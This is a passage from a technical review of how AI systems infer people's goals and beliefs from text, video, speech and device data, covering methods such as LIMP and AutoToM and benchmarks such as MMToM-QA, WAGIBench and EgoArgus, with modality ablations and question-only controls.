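Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) replaced the symbols with ordinary sentences in *MuMA-ToM*. Their method, Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning (LIMP), handles two people who may be helping or hindering each other. A VLM describes the actions and speech in the video, and a language model combines this description with the text. Researchers don't have to design a notation for each new setting or train a language model to use it.

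LIMP can also fill some gaps in the video. If the VLM outputs only that someone "grabs some object", the language model may infer from the text that the object was juice. If someone takes a carrot from the fridge, the language model infers that the carrot was there to begin with. Filling these gaps raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%.

A language model may use the text to fill in an action that was not observed. If it infers that the person took juice because the text mentioned juice, that action adds no evidence beyond the text. Treating it as an independent observation would make the assistant too confident that the person wanted juice.

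LIMP considers three things about each person: their beliefs about the surroundings, whether they mean to help, hinder or act independently, and what they think the other person wants. For each answer to the question, it forms a hypothesis $H$ about all three. The probability of $H$ is then proportional to

$$P(H) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid \text{history}, H)\; \pi(u_t \mid \text{history}, H)$$

The history contains the initial state and everything both people have done and said so far. GPT-4o estimates both probabilities at each step. In one example, someone puts a potato in the fridge and later tells the other person it is there. Someone trying to hinder the other person would be unlikely to say this, because it is true and helps that person find the potato.

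Including the history also guards against double counting. If the record shows that a person has just filled the kettle, "I'm filling the kettle" should be about equally probable under every goal. How well this works in practice depends on how well the language model estimates the probabilities. The model seems better at predicting behaviour from a known goal than at inferring a goal from behaviour, since LIMP answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly with inverse planning and 55.3% without it.

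### Letting a language model choose what to consider

BIP-ALM always considers a person's goal and belief, and LIMP considers a fixed set of three unknowns about a person. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to choose which unknowns to consider, propose a few possible values for each, discard unlikely ones and estimate the probabilities for Bayes' rule.

AutoToM starts with as few unknowns as possible and looks only at the latest step. It then scores its model of the situation:

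$$U = -H - \alpha\,|M|$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of unknowns in the model, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each one. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds the unknown, such as a goal or a belief, that improves it most. If that doesn't help enough, it adds an earlier step. It stops when the score passes a threshold or no further addition improves it.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model leaves out her actions and gives each answer a probability of 0.50, which puts the score below the threshold. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to start arranging roses they knew were damaged, so the action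 is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

The score rewards even unjustified confidence. In the kitchen example, counting the kettle twice lowers entropy from 1.47 bits to 1.10, so the faulty calculation would score higher than the correct one if both had the same number of unknowns. Confidence is a reasonable guide only when the likelihoods are sound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can estimate them poorly when several hypotheses are similar. The system also sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or fails to add an unknown that matters.

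Automation reduced accuracy only slightly. AutoToM answered 75.5% of the questions in *MMToM-QA* correctly when it chose the unknowns itself, compared with 79.8% when the researchers specified them. It did not process the video in this test. It received a text description that already combined both inputs, so the result measures how well it reasons about a description, but not how well it can produce one.

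### Missing goals, imperfect planners and errors in perception

Combining words and actions can make an assistant more confident in a wrong answer if the true goal isn't on its list of possible goals. Somebody making hot chocolate might also fill the kettle and ask for milk. If hot chocolate is missing from the list, the assistant still gives tea a probability of 0.81. Adding hot chocolate to the list, with the same prior and likelihoods as tea, would give each a probability of 0.45.

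CLIPS considers every goal on a fixed list, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say becomes impractical when there are too many goals, plans and commands. BIP-ALM and LIMP take their hypotheses from the answer choices supplied with a question, which a real assistant wouldn't have. AutoToM can propose its own hypotheses, but it can still leave out the right one.

CLIPS also relies on a planner and a formal description of each setting, including a list of the actions worth mentioning. The planner uses a fairly simple model of how people behave. Ying and colleagues noticed that their similar model could make errors when the person stood still for a few extra steps, which people often do in a kitchen, for example while the kettle boils. LIMP replaces the planner with a language model, so nobody has to write rules for each setting, but it is harder to check why an action received a particular probability.

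Errors in perception affect all these methods, but an assistant can allow for them as it would for an uncertain layout. Suppose a camera system reports kettle-filling 90% of the time when the person is filling the kettle, and 10% of the time when they aren't. The likelihood of the report is then 0.46 for tea and coffee, and 0.14 for cereal and toast. When the report is combined with the request for milk, the probability of tea is 0.69, compared with 0.81 if perception were free of error, and the probability of cereal is 0.21 instead of 0.09.

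BIP-ALM and LIMP don't include such error rates and pass on a single account of what happened. Shi and colleagues found that the VLM sometimes reported that a person had taken something from the fridge when they had only opened and closed it. The text couldn't correct this mistake, so LIMP interpreted an action that never happened.

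## Tests with text only, video only and both

The most direct way to measure what a channel contributes is to remove it and measure how much performance changes, which is called a modality ablation. *MMToM-QA*, the set of test questions that came with BIP-ALM, allows this for both people and models because each question can be asked with text and video together, text only, or video only.

The test has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for something at home, with 36 actions per video on average. Its 600 questions each refer to a moment in one of the videos. Half ask about the person's goal and half about their beliefs. There are two possible answers, neither of them certain but one much more likely than the other. The researchers recruited 180 people and tested them on a random sample of 120 questions, with five people answering each question in each condition. These are the percentages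 they got right:

| Questions | Text and video | Text only | Video only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All belief questions | 97.5 | 91.0 | 73.3 |
| All goal questions | 88.5 | 74.0 | 64.6 |
| Goal questions where the person closes a container without taking anything | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 |

Guessing would score about 50%. People did best with both channels in every row, and they usually did better with text than with video.

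### What each channel leaves out

The earlier question about Emily, who wants either a cupcake or a wine glass, shows why people need both text and video. The text gives the locations of the two objects but doesn't mention that she walked past the glass, so someone with only the text could suppose that she hasn't noticed it. Someone with only the video sees her pass the glass and perhaps head for the microwave, but can't see the cupcake inside.

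In a similar scene, where a person was looking for a cupcake, missing facts changed BIP-ALM's prediction of the person's next action. The video showed that the person was close to the microwave but not what was inside it, so with video only, the model predicted that the person would walk to the cabinets. The text gave the cupcake's location but not the person's, so with text only, it predicted that the person would walk to the microwave. With both, it predicted that the person would open the microwave, which is what happened.

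Human participants didn't need the video to answer some questions. When asked what a person about to open a container expected to find inside, they scored about 96% with either text alone or text and video together.

### Why video won when a person took nothing

In one type of goal question, the person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. In one example, according to the text, the first kitchen cabinet contains a bag of chips, and Mary walks to it, opens it and closes it. The question is whether she wants the chips or a condiment bottle. The bottle is the better answer, because someone who wanted the chips would have taken them. This is the same inference as in the example of the cupboard full of plates.

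In a similar question, Karen wants either a plate or a salmon, and she opens an oven that contains a plate. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, BIP-ALM's numbers imply that the probability that she wants the salmon falls to 42% when she opens the oven and rises to 57% when she closes it without taking the plate.

People answered 76.7% of these questions correctly from the video and 65.0% from the text, although they usually did better with text. The wording of the text is a likely reason. The chips are listed as the contents of the cabinet Mary has just visited, which makes them a tempting answer, and there is no mention that she left them there. Readers have to notice that a step is missing, while viewers see her walk away with nothing. The sample probably included only about 15 questions of this type, so the 12-point gap could be due to chance.

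However, the scores of early models support the explanation. Given only the text, GPT-4 got 2.7% of these questions right. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so GPT-4 was systematically choosing the wrong answer. GPT-4V scored 48.0% with video alone and 4.0% with both video and text. The researchers suggest that it answered as if the goal had to be one of the objects in the container.

### Model scores from 2024 and after

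On all 600 questions, GPT-4 scored 48.0% with text only, and GPT-4V scored 46.0% with video only and 44.0% with both text and video. BIP-ALM, using a small Llama 2 model, scored 70.5% with text only, 61.2% with video only and 76.7% with both. On the goal questions alone, BIP-ALM scored 58.7% with text only, 58.3% with video only and 73.3% with both.

GPT-4's errors on belief questions were just as systematic. It answered correctly 97% of the time when the person's belief was true and 12% of the time when it was false. This is perspective leakage, since the text revealed what was in the container and GPT-4 answered as though the person knew it too.

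These scores depend on more than the choice of channel. GPT-4V saw only eight frames from clips that averaged 1,902 frames. BIP-ALM received exact object outlines and body positions from the simulator, so its video score excludes most recognition errors. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's text score from 48.0% to 66.2%, a larger change than the difference between people's scores with text alone and with both channels.

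AutoToM (2025) scored 79.8%, slightly above BIP-ALM and well below the 93.0% that people averaged over all the questions. However, it didn't have to process the video. These scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

### What the simulator supplied

GPT-4 produced the text in *MMToM-QA* by rewriting the simulator's record in fluent English. The text lists the contents of closed cupboards, and its descriptions of actions are always accurate. As in ALFWorld, the text therefore contains facts that the images lack, which probably explains much of the 9-point lead of text over video on goal questions.

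The text is also a narrator's account of what the person does and includes nothing the person says. The text-only condition therefore measures how well an observer can reason from a report of someone's behaviour. It gives no evidence about the value of requests, hints or feedback.

The researchers chose the questions using an ideal observer, a program that used the simulator's record to eliminate every combination of goal and belief that didn't fit the person's actions. Each question pairs an explanation that remained with one the observer had eliminated. The questions therefore leave out moments when both goals are still possible, which are common in real life. Somebody filling a kettle, for example, may want tea or a hot-water bottle. People's 88.5% is their accuracy at moments when the full evidence favours one answer.

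Planning software produced the behaviour in the main test, and real people search less tidily. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had three people steer the simulated character towards assigned goals in two new apartments, and wrote 120 questions about what the character did. BIP-ALM scored 77.0% with both text and video, 67.9% with text only and 63.1% with video only, close to its scores on the main test. This gives some reassurance about using the planner, although steering a simulated character is still very different from everyday life at home, and only three people took part.

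### Two people who may help or hinder each other

Shi and colleagues criticised *MMToM-QA* because its text and video both cover the person's activity and surroundings, which makes it hard to tell which information came from which channel. Their test, *MuMA-ToM*, separates the information. It has 225 interactions between two simulated people and 900 questions with three options each. The two people talk in 150 of the interactions. In the other 75, the text describes half of what happens and the video shows the other half.

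In one example, Michael asks where the carrot is and Mary sends him to the microwave. The observer has to assume that Mary knows what is in the microwave and decide whether she was helping, hindering or indifferent. The conversation alone makes her sound helpful. The video shows that there is no carrot in the microwave, so she was misleading him. Gemini 1.5 Pro couldn't identify the carrot in the video and answered that she was helping.

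Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions and averaged 93.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best general-purpose model at 56.4%, and LIMP scored 76.6%. On questions about whether someone was helping or hindering, people scored 94.4%, LIMP 67.7% and the best general-purpose model 45.6%. Guessing would score 33% on those questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Failures of vision were only part of the problem. GPT-4o scored 50.6% from the original inputs and just 53.2% when the researchers gave it an exact record of the actions. Gemini, for example, treated any answer to a question as an attempt to help, even if the answer was false.

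Shi and colleagues did not test people or models with one channel removed. The results of such a test would partly reflect their design, because removing either channel is bound to lower performance when each holds half of the necessary facts. The size of the drop would show how well they separated the facts, but would be weak evidence of how often an assistant in a real home would need both channels. The questions also state an assumption, such as what Mary knows, that an assistant would have to work out for itself.

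### Real actors, and answers that give themselves away

*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,335 four-option multiple-choice questions about 168 short films with human actors. The questions cover intentions, desires, beliefs, emotions and sarcasm. One question is why an old man gives a bearded man a beer and then leaves the cabin. The answer is that he wants the bearded man to follow him so that they can talk outside.

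Three people who watched the films with sound averaged 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions. The best model, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 62.1% from a transcript of the relevant scene and 67.7% when it also received video frames. On these short scenes, adding frames raised the score of every model that took both inputs by 3 to 10 points. When the models received the whole film up to that moment, adding frames usually helped less, and it lowered one model's score.

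Most of these models received 64 frames regardless of clip length. An average scene therefore got more than one frame per second, but the longer clips got only one every six seconds, so a brief glance could easily fall between frames. Sparse sampling can't be the whole problem, though, because Villa-Cueva and colleagues found that adding frames did not improve the scores.

The researchers also tested whether models could answer without the film. In an early pilot, four models that saw only the questions and options were right 55% to 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People tend to write wrong answers that are recognisably wrong, perhaps because they are less specific or less sensible than the right one. For the main test, the researchers therefore had a language model answer each new question six times without the film, with the options shuffled. If it chose the right answer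 five or more times, the software showed the writer a message that the wrong answers were too easy to spot.

This helped, but it didn't remove the problem. The same four models produced these percentages on the final questions, with the last two columns covering only the relevant scene:

| Model | Question and options only | With transcript | With transcript and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
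| InternVL2.5 8B | 36.3 | 45.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| LongVA-7B | 34.9 | 41.5 | 44.5 |

LLaVA-Video-7B's final score is 27 points above guessing. Of those, 15 came from the question and options, 5.5 from adding the transcript and 6.4 from adding the video. Without the score for the question and options alone, a reader would credit the transcript with all of the first 20 points. The video might have contributed more if it had been added before the transcript, but the study did not test video without dialogue.

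### Why tests need a question-only control

A *question-only control* gives the model the question and any answer options but none of the evidence. Its score is the baseline for measuring how much each channel helps. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes this control in a test of social understanding that goes well beyond goals. The test's 1,000 questions about 630 recorded episodes cover what people feel and need, when to speak to them, what to say or do, and when to leave them alone. Most are multiple choice, and 110 are open-ended.

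The researchers ran the control on two fairly small models, with these results:

| Input | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.04% | 57.22% |
| Transcript only | 67.04% | 60.05% |
| Frames only | 73.44% | 65.67% |
| All inputs | 76.54% | 69.65% |

Qwen3.5-9B gets two-thirds of the questions right with the transcript, but the first row shows that it gets almost as many right with the question alone. Adding the transcript raises the question-only score by 3.0 points, adding the frames raises it by 9.4, and adding all the inputs raises it by 12.5. Most of the score therefore comes from general knowledge and from the way the questions are worded. For instance, a question about how to respond to someone in distress may have only one considerate option.

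The models' explanations did not reveal this guessing. Hu and colleagues calculated a second score that reduced the credit for a correct answer if the model's explanation was incoherent or didn't match the cues in the episode. Qwen3.5-9B kept about 87% of its credit with all the inputs and about 89% with only the question. The questions and options probably mention many of the cues, so a model can write a fitting explanation of an episode it never saw.

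A related control replaces the relevant evidence with unrelated evidence. On 40 questions that depended on earlier conversations, Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.5% with no record of those conversations, 45.0% with an unrelated record and 82.5% with the right one. Adding unrelated text barely helped, so nearly all of the improvement with the right record must have come from its content.

*MMToM-QA* has no question-only condition, and its belief questions may need one. In two of the three types, the right answer is always that the person thinks the object is in the container, and in the third it is always that the person thinks it isn't. Each type has 100 questions, so someone who ignored the evidence and always answered that the person thinks the object is there would get 67% right. People who didn't know this pattern may not have benefited from it, but a model trained on similar questions could.

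The strongest models in *PsycheMME* did about as well as people. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 85.7% on the full test, and five people averaged 84.8% on a sample of 300 questions. Questions about what someone needs are the closest to goal inference. Gemini 3.6 Flash did better than Claude Opus 5 on the multiple-choice versions of these, but on the 35 open questions, Claude gave a complete answer 69% of the time and Gemini 29%. An assistant in a kitchen has no list of options, so the open questions are closer to its task. Hu and colleagues did not remove channels from either of these models, so the ablation may not describe how the strongest models use video.

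### Why a channel has no single value

How much a channel helps depends on what the observer already has. The table shows how many percentage points video added in two of the tests, both when the observer had only the question and when the observer also had the text or transcript. The figures for people are based on an assumed score of 50% with the question alone.

| Observer and questions | Added to the question alone | Added to the text |
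|---|---|---|
| People, goals in *MMToM-QA* | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| People, beliefs in *MMToM-QA* | 23.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, *PsycheMME* | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| MiniCPM-V4.5, *PsycheMME* | 8.5 | 9.6 |

People scored 91.0% on belief questions from the text alone, so video could have added at most 9 points. Goal questions left more room for improvement, and the video supplied facts missing from the text. The benefit of video also depends on whether the dialogue comes as a transcript or as audio. In *MoMentS*, adding video frames raised the score of one model, VideoLLaMA2, by 4.7 points with the transcript and by 9.4 points with the audio, mainly because the model processed the audio less accurately than the transcript.

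Averages also hide large differences between types of question. Removing the video from *PsycheMME* lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 9.5 points overall, but by 31 points on questions about who was speaking, looking or acting. In *MoMentS*, video raised scores by an average of 7.9 points on questions that relied on body language and 3.6 points on those that relied on speech. The measured benefit of video therefore depends on the mix of questions in a test, even with the same model and films.

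Adding the text to the video in *MMToM-QA* raised people's accuracy on goal questions by 24 points but lowered GPT-4V's by 12. Almost all of GPT-4V's drop came from the questions about a person closing a container without taking anything.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of what an observer has learned. If a glance at the teapot raises the probability that the person wants tea from 55% to 95%, a multiple-choice score doesn't change, because tea was already the observer's best guess. But the added certainty would help an assistant a great deal in deciding whether to pour the water or ask first.

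## Inferring goals from wearable cameras, speech and device data

Smart glasses can film what is in front of the wearer, pick up speech and connect to a phone that holds a calendar and messages. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Meta on training VLMs to predict a wearer's goals from such data, so that the wearer doesn't have to spell out every request.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of goal inference called WAGIBench. It has 3,477 recordings, 29 hours in all, by 348 people wearing Meta's research glasses. The participants followed 165 short scripts, each with a goal the researchers had chosen. In one script, the participant puts something in a recycling bin and then has a different kind of item in front of them, and the goal is to search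 for whether that second item can be recycled. About two-thirds of the goals are searches, and the rest include setting reminders, shopping and playing music. A goal in WAGIBench is therefore something the wearer might ask a device to do, which is narrower than the outcome they want.

Scripts give each recording a known goal, which ordinary video lacks. But people acting out a script may make the goal more obvious than they would in daily life, as participants in the earlier experiments did when they were showing someone a goal. The researchers also cut everything off-script, which reduced the usable recordings from 155 hours to 29.

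Each recording comes with four channels, and the script determines which of them matter:

- **Video.** Most models received 32 frames from each recording, which lasted 30 seconds on average.
- **Audio.** Speech-recognition software turned the speech into a transcript. Other sounds were lost.
- **Device data.** A language model wrote the contents of seven apps, such as a calendar, messages and maps. About a quarter of the recordings have a useful clue in this data, and in the rest it is all irrelevant.
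- **History.** The model received text about up to five earlier recordings by the same person, including the goal of each one. History matters in 535 recordings, and for these one of the earlier recordings follows the same script.

### Recognising a goal and producing one

WAGIBench scores models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the wearer's goal from four options. The wrong options are goals from elsewhere in the data, and each recording has one question with similar options and one with dissimilar options. In the open-ended version, the model writes a goal itself, such as a search with a particular query. A language model then acts as judge and gives the answer 1 if it is very relevant, 0.5 if it is borderline and 0 if it is irrelevant. These are some of the average scores:

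| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.877 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.876 | 0.498 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.715 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.431 | 0.320 |

Multiple-choice options make a goal much easier to identify. In one recording, a person rubs a stain on a carpet, and the options are removing a stain, fixing a vacuum cleaner, cutting a melon and displaying soft toys. A model can reject two of these without understanding what the person is doing. In the open-ended version, it has to come up with stain removal on its own. Ma and colleagues found the same difficulty in text, where models ranked a list of goals well but often failed to write the right one. The ranking of two models can even reverse between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The small Qwen model easily beats Llama on the first but loses to it on the second, although Llama received only one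 frame per recording.

Multiple choice can also be too strict. In one video a person draws a vase, and the options include searching for drawing tutorials and searching for pictures of vases and flowers. All the human raters chose the tutorials, which counted as wrong.

Veerabadran and colleagues take GPT-4.1's average open-ended score of 0.55 to mean that the model produced relevant goals 55% of the time. But the same average could also mean that 40% of the answers were very relevant and 30% were borderline. Their conference abstract gives the best result as about 57%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current assistants.

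For comparison, eleven people answered multiple-choice questions about recordings in which only video and speech mattered. They were right 93% of the time when the options were similar and 97% when they were dissimilar, compared with 84% and 91% for the best model. The people heard the original sound, while the models read a transcript. This test left out device data and history because people had trouble reading that much of it on a screen, so there is no human score for either.

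The open-ended scores depend on the judge's accuracy, so human raters watched the videos and scored goals that different models had proposed. The researchers then compared how the judge and the raters ranked pairs of these goals. A judge given the script's cues and the reference goal agreed with the raters 76.8% of the time, about as often as another person did (75.2%). A judge given only a caption of the video agreed 63.0% of the time. Captions evidently leave out some of what the raters saw, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the better judge also had the reference goal.

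### What the other channels added to video

To measure the value of each channel, Veerabadran and colleagues took the recordings in which that channel mattered and compared video alone with video plus the channel. The largest gains in score were 35% on multiple choice and 30% on open-ended answers. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Starting from a score of 0.40, a gain of 30 points would give 0.70, while a relative gain of 30% would give 0.52. The results for individual recordings in Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench* dataset could show which is correct for the open-ended version.

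Speech helped more than device data or history. The researchers suspected that useful clues in those two channels were buried in irrelevant material, so they repeated the test without it. Scores rose by up to 12% with only the relevant app entries and by up to 5.6% with only the relevant earlier recording. Large models improved less because they were already better at filtering out irrelevant material. They also handled all four channels at once, while the irrelevant channels interfered with small and medium models' answers.

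In one recording, the wearer had just watched the trailer for *Inside Out 2*, and their calendar listed several trips to see films. Qwen2.5-VL-72B could not identify the film from the video alone, but with the device data it suggested searching for showtimes. In another recording, the calendar listed a date for playing the board game Clue with a friend, but the model suggested something about board games only after the researchers had removed everything else from the device data.

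The model sometimes missed the goal even when the device data contained only the relevant clue. One wearer had a university application deadline in their calendar, and the goal was to look up information about applying. A Christmas tree was in the background, and the model suggested searching for decorating ideas, even when the deadline was the only device data it had. Models can therefore give too much weight to a striking object as well as to words.

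### How much of the gain came from words

The models received speech, device data and history as text, so the test compares video alone with video plus text. Some of the gain probably came from adding text, which these models handle well, rather than from combining different kinds of sensory input.

Participants often came close to stating their goal aloud. One goes through a list of tasks and says, "I'm not sure how to file my taxes," when the goal is to search for how to file taxes. In another recording, someone gets hurt outdoors and says they should look for a chiropractor online and make an appointment. Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed both goals from the video alone but got both right with the transcript. Using the transcript this way is closer to following an instruction than to inferring a goal from sound.

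The history could also reveal the answer. In one bedtime recording, the goal is to play white noise for just under two minutes, and the history includes a similar bedtime scene in which the person played white noise for about two minutes. A real assistant could keep such a record, but the example tests whether a model can find a matching episode among five, which is easier than working out a preference from behaviour.

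Every combination of channels in the comparison included the video, so the results don't show how many of the goals a model could infer from the transcript alone.

Converting every input to text can also hide how useful a channel is. In one failure, the wearer said he was looking for his keys, but the transcript was empty. A person listening to the recording would have known his goal. The measured gain from speech therefore depends on what people said, how directly they said it and how well the software transcribed it.

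### Goals, beliefs and next actions

In WAGIBench, researchers assigned the goals. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses clips from Ego4D, a large collection of egocentric videos of everyday activities. Nobody had recorded what the wearers wanted or believed, so GPT-4 Turbo was given a written narration of each clip, including what happened later. It selected a moment and generated the wearer's goal and belief at that point, along with a summary of their next three actions. It generated plausible wrong options using only the narration up to that moment.

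Li and colleagues removed questions that GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3.1 could reliably answer from the options alone. This is the same control that exposed guessing in *PsycheMME*, and it eliminated roughly three-quarters of the goal questions. After people had checked what remained, there were 351 questions about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about next actions. The accuracies were approximately as follows:

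| Question | Guessing | People | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33% | nearly 90% | over 80% |
| Belief | 25% | 70% | just over 50% |
| Next actions | 25% | 77% | just over 50% |

Goals were the easiest to infer for both people and models, partly because of how the questions were designed. The wrong answers about goals could be quite unlike the true goal, whereas GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong beliefs and actions to fit it. For example, a camera wearer repairing a lawn mower might believe that the oil is low or that the blade is loose. Both beliefs fit the goal, so to choose between them, the observer has to remember that the wearer checked the oil a few minutes earlier.

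Only four people took part, and the belief answers come from a language model's interpretation of a narration, not from the wearers. The scores therefore measure agreement with a plausible interpretation. The wrong options were also plausible, which may be one reason people scored only 70%.

EgoToM also allows a comparison between narrations and video frames. When given very little context, models did noticeably better with a few frames than with a few lines of narration. At the end of one clip, the wearer was reaching for scissors. The reach was visible in the video, but the narration hadn't mentioned it, and models that relied on the text struggled to predict what came next. Longer narrations helped more than longer videos did, partly because a longer narration contains more lines, while a longer video gave the models the same number of frames, spaced further apart.

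### One frame or the whole clip

Inverse planning infers a goal from a sequence of actions, so it should work better with a whole clip than with a single image. A hand holding a mug next to an open cupboard, for example, could be putting the mug away or taking it out, and the earlier frames would show which.

Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EgoIntent*, tested how well models infer a person's goals from wearable-camera video. They divided 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 steps of up to ten seconds and cut each one off just before its outcome became visible. Models had to describe what the person was trying to do, why that step mattered to the wider task and what the person would do next. A language model scored the answers out of 100 against human annotations. On a sample of 320 steps, people averaged 70.7 and the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, averaged 53.8.

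The researchers then varied the input to four models on 640 steps. The table shows how much scores changed with frames in the correct order instead of shuffled, with the whole clip instead of only its last frame, and with the preceding 15 seconds added. An asterisk marks differences whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Correct order | Whole clip | 15 seconds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
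| Molmo2-8B | +2.4* | −2.7* | −3.6* |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | +1.4 | −3.1* | −5.9* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.6 | −7.4* | −1.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | −0.3 | −1.4 | −6.4* |

The models relied mostly on what was visible at the end of the clip. Three of the four scored higher with the last frame alone than with the whole clip, and only Molmo2-8B clearly benefited from seeing the frames in the correct order. The models weren't simply guessing from the type of place, since their scores were 34 to 41 points lower when they had only the name of the scene.

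The design somewhat favours the last frame, because the clip is cut just before the outcome, when the positions of the hand and the object are likely to be most revealing. But that doesn't explain why models would do worse with the whole clip than with the last frame alone. The earlier frames seem to have made the models rely less on the last one, which was the most useful.

The result for history needs more caution because the models always received 16 frames, so adding 15 seconds of history left fewer frames for the current step. Performance fell most, by about 10 points, for steps shorter than a second. Adding a few older frames while keeping all the current ones might still help.

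Predicting the next action was the hardest task for every model, and sometimes there was no single right answer. The human participants thought that several next actions were reasonable in 33% of steps and that the next action could not be reliably predicted in another 29%. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 30 for matching what the person did next, but a separate judge gave it 73 for proposing feasible actions.

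### When speech contradicts the video

In WAGIBench, speech usually supports the correct answer. *EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) adds dialogue to first-person videos, and this dialogue can help, distract or mislead. In one example, the user claims to have turned off a tap, but the video shows it still running. The test has 6,978 multiple-choice questions, mostly about the scene or the next action, and 789 generated episodes about whether and when an assistant should step in.

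Seven vision-language models averaged 63.0% accuracy on questions that needed both the dialogue and the video. When the dialogue contradicted the video, they averaged 18.5%, below the 25% they would get by guessing. Each of these questions had at least one wrong option that matched the false dialogue, and the models often chose it. Larger models such as Qwen3.5-Plus failed in the same way as small ones.

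To confirm that the words were to blame, Tang and colleagues removed the contradictory dialogue from 200 questions and ran four of the models again:

| Model | With contradictory dialogue | Without dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 16.0% | 57.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 13.0% | 56.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 10.5% | 51.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 27.5% | 61.5% |

The models could answer more than half of the questions from the video, so they had extracted the relevant information but followed the words instead. This text dominance makes a wearable assistant unreliable when the wearer has made a mistake.

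Unrelated dialogue did much less harm. Removing it changed the scores of the four retested models by no more than 2 points. The seven models averaged only 41.5% on questions with unrelated dialogue, probably less because it distracted them than because those questions had no helpful dialogue to make them easier.

Making a model attend more to the images didn't solve the problem. At the strongest setting, Qwen3.5-2B still answered only about 18% of the contradictory questions correctly, and its accuracy on questions that needed both channels fell from about 69% to 37%.

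The contradictory questions assume that the video is right and the dialogue is wrong, which is reasonable for facts about the scene. But the remark about the tap, like the earlier request for milk that had run out, is still good evidence of what the person believes and wants.

### Goals from screen activity

An assistant could observe every tap and page on a device's screen. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) tests whether an observer can reconstruct a person's task from such a record. Human observers' descriptions fully matched the true task 80% of the time for websites and 76% for phone apps, and most of the others matched partially.

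On the phone tasks, two people's descriptions of the task matched each other 94% of the time, considerably more often than they matched the true task. Both people seem to have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, which sometimes left out part of the goal. For example, a recording of someone booking the cheapest flight may not show whether the person chose it for its price or its departure time.

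The models in that study, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, received screenshots with a text description of each action. For websites, the researchers also drew a red box on the screenshot around the element the person had used, because the text didn't always identify it.

A full screen recording contains many almost identical frames, so *FC-MIR* (2025) selects key frames before a model infers the goal. This makes inference faster and, according to the paper, more accurate. But key frames may not show how long the person paused. Someone who hesitates on a payment page for a minute, perhaps because of doubts about the price, could produce the same few images as someone who goes straight through.

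*KnowU-Bench* (2026) criticises existing tests of phone assistants for measuring only whether an agent can recover a person's intent from a fixed log. In these tests, the agent can't ask a question or find out whether its suggestion was welcome. Two of the tests it discusses, ProactiveMobile and PIRA-Bench, mainly score predicted sequences of functions or rankings of suggestions.

No one seems to have measured yet whether images or text logs reveal more about a person's goal on a screen. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026) compares text alone with text plus screenshots, but for agents that carry out tasks on a phone. Those agents are given the goal and need to find the right button. An agent that infers the goal also needs a record of what the person read before pressing the button, so the input that works better for carrying out tasks may not work better for inferring goals.

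## How vision-language models use and neglect what they see

The models that inferred goals from smart-glasses video were mostly VLMs, which write an answer directly, without a separate planner or a list of goals. This makes it hard to tell why one gets a goal wrong. The model may never have received the relevant detail, or it may have received the detail but not used it.

### From a camera frame to an answer

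Suppose an assistant films someone for 30 seconds as they fill a kettle and glance at a teapot. At 30 frames per second, the recording has 900 frames, but a VLM often receives only a few dozen. If it receives 32 evenly spaced frames, a glance lasting a third of a second has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in at least one.

Software then shrinks each frame and cuts it into small squares called patches. For example, a frame of 336 × 336 pixels makes 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. If the person's face is 28 pixels wide, it fills about four patches and each eye is a few pixels across, which is probably too small to show where the person is looking.

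An *image encoder*, a neural network trained on pictures, converts each patch into a list of numbers that describes its content and surroundings. Many models merge neighbouring patches to save computation, and merging them in groups of four would leave 144 lists per frame. Projection then converts the lists into tokens in the format that the language model uses for text. The model processes these tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.

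The language model processes this sequence in many layers. In each layer, *attention* lets every token draw information from itself and the tokens before it. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

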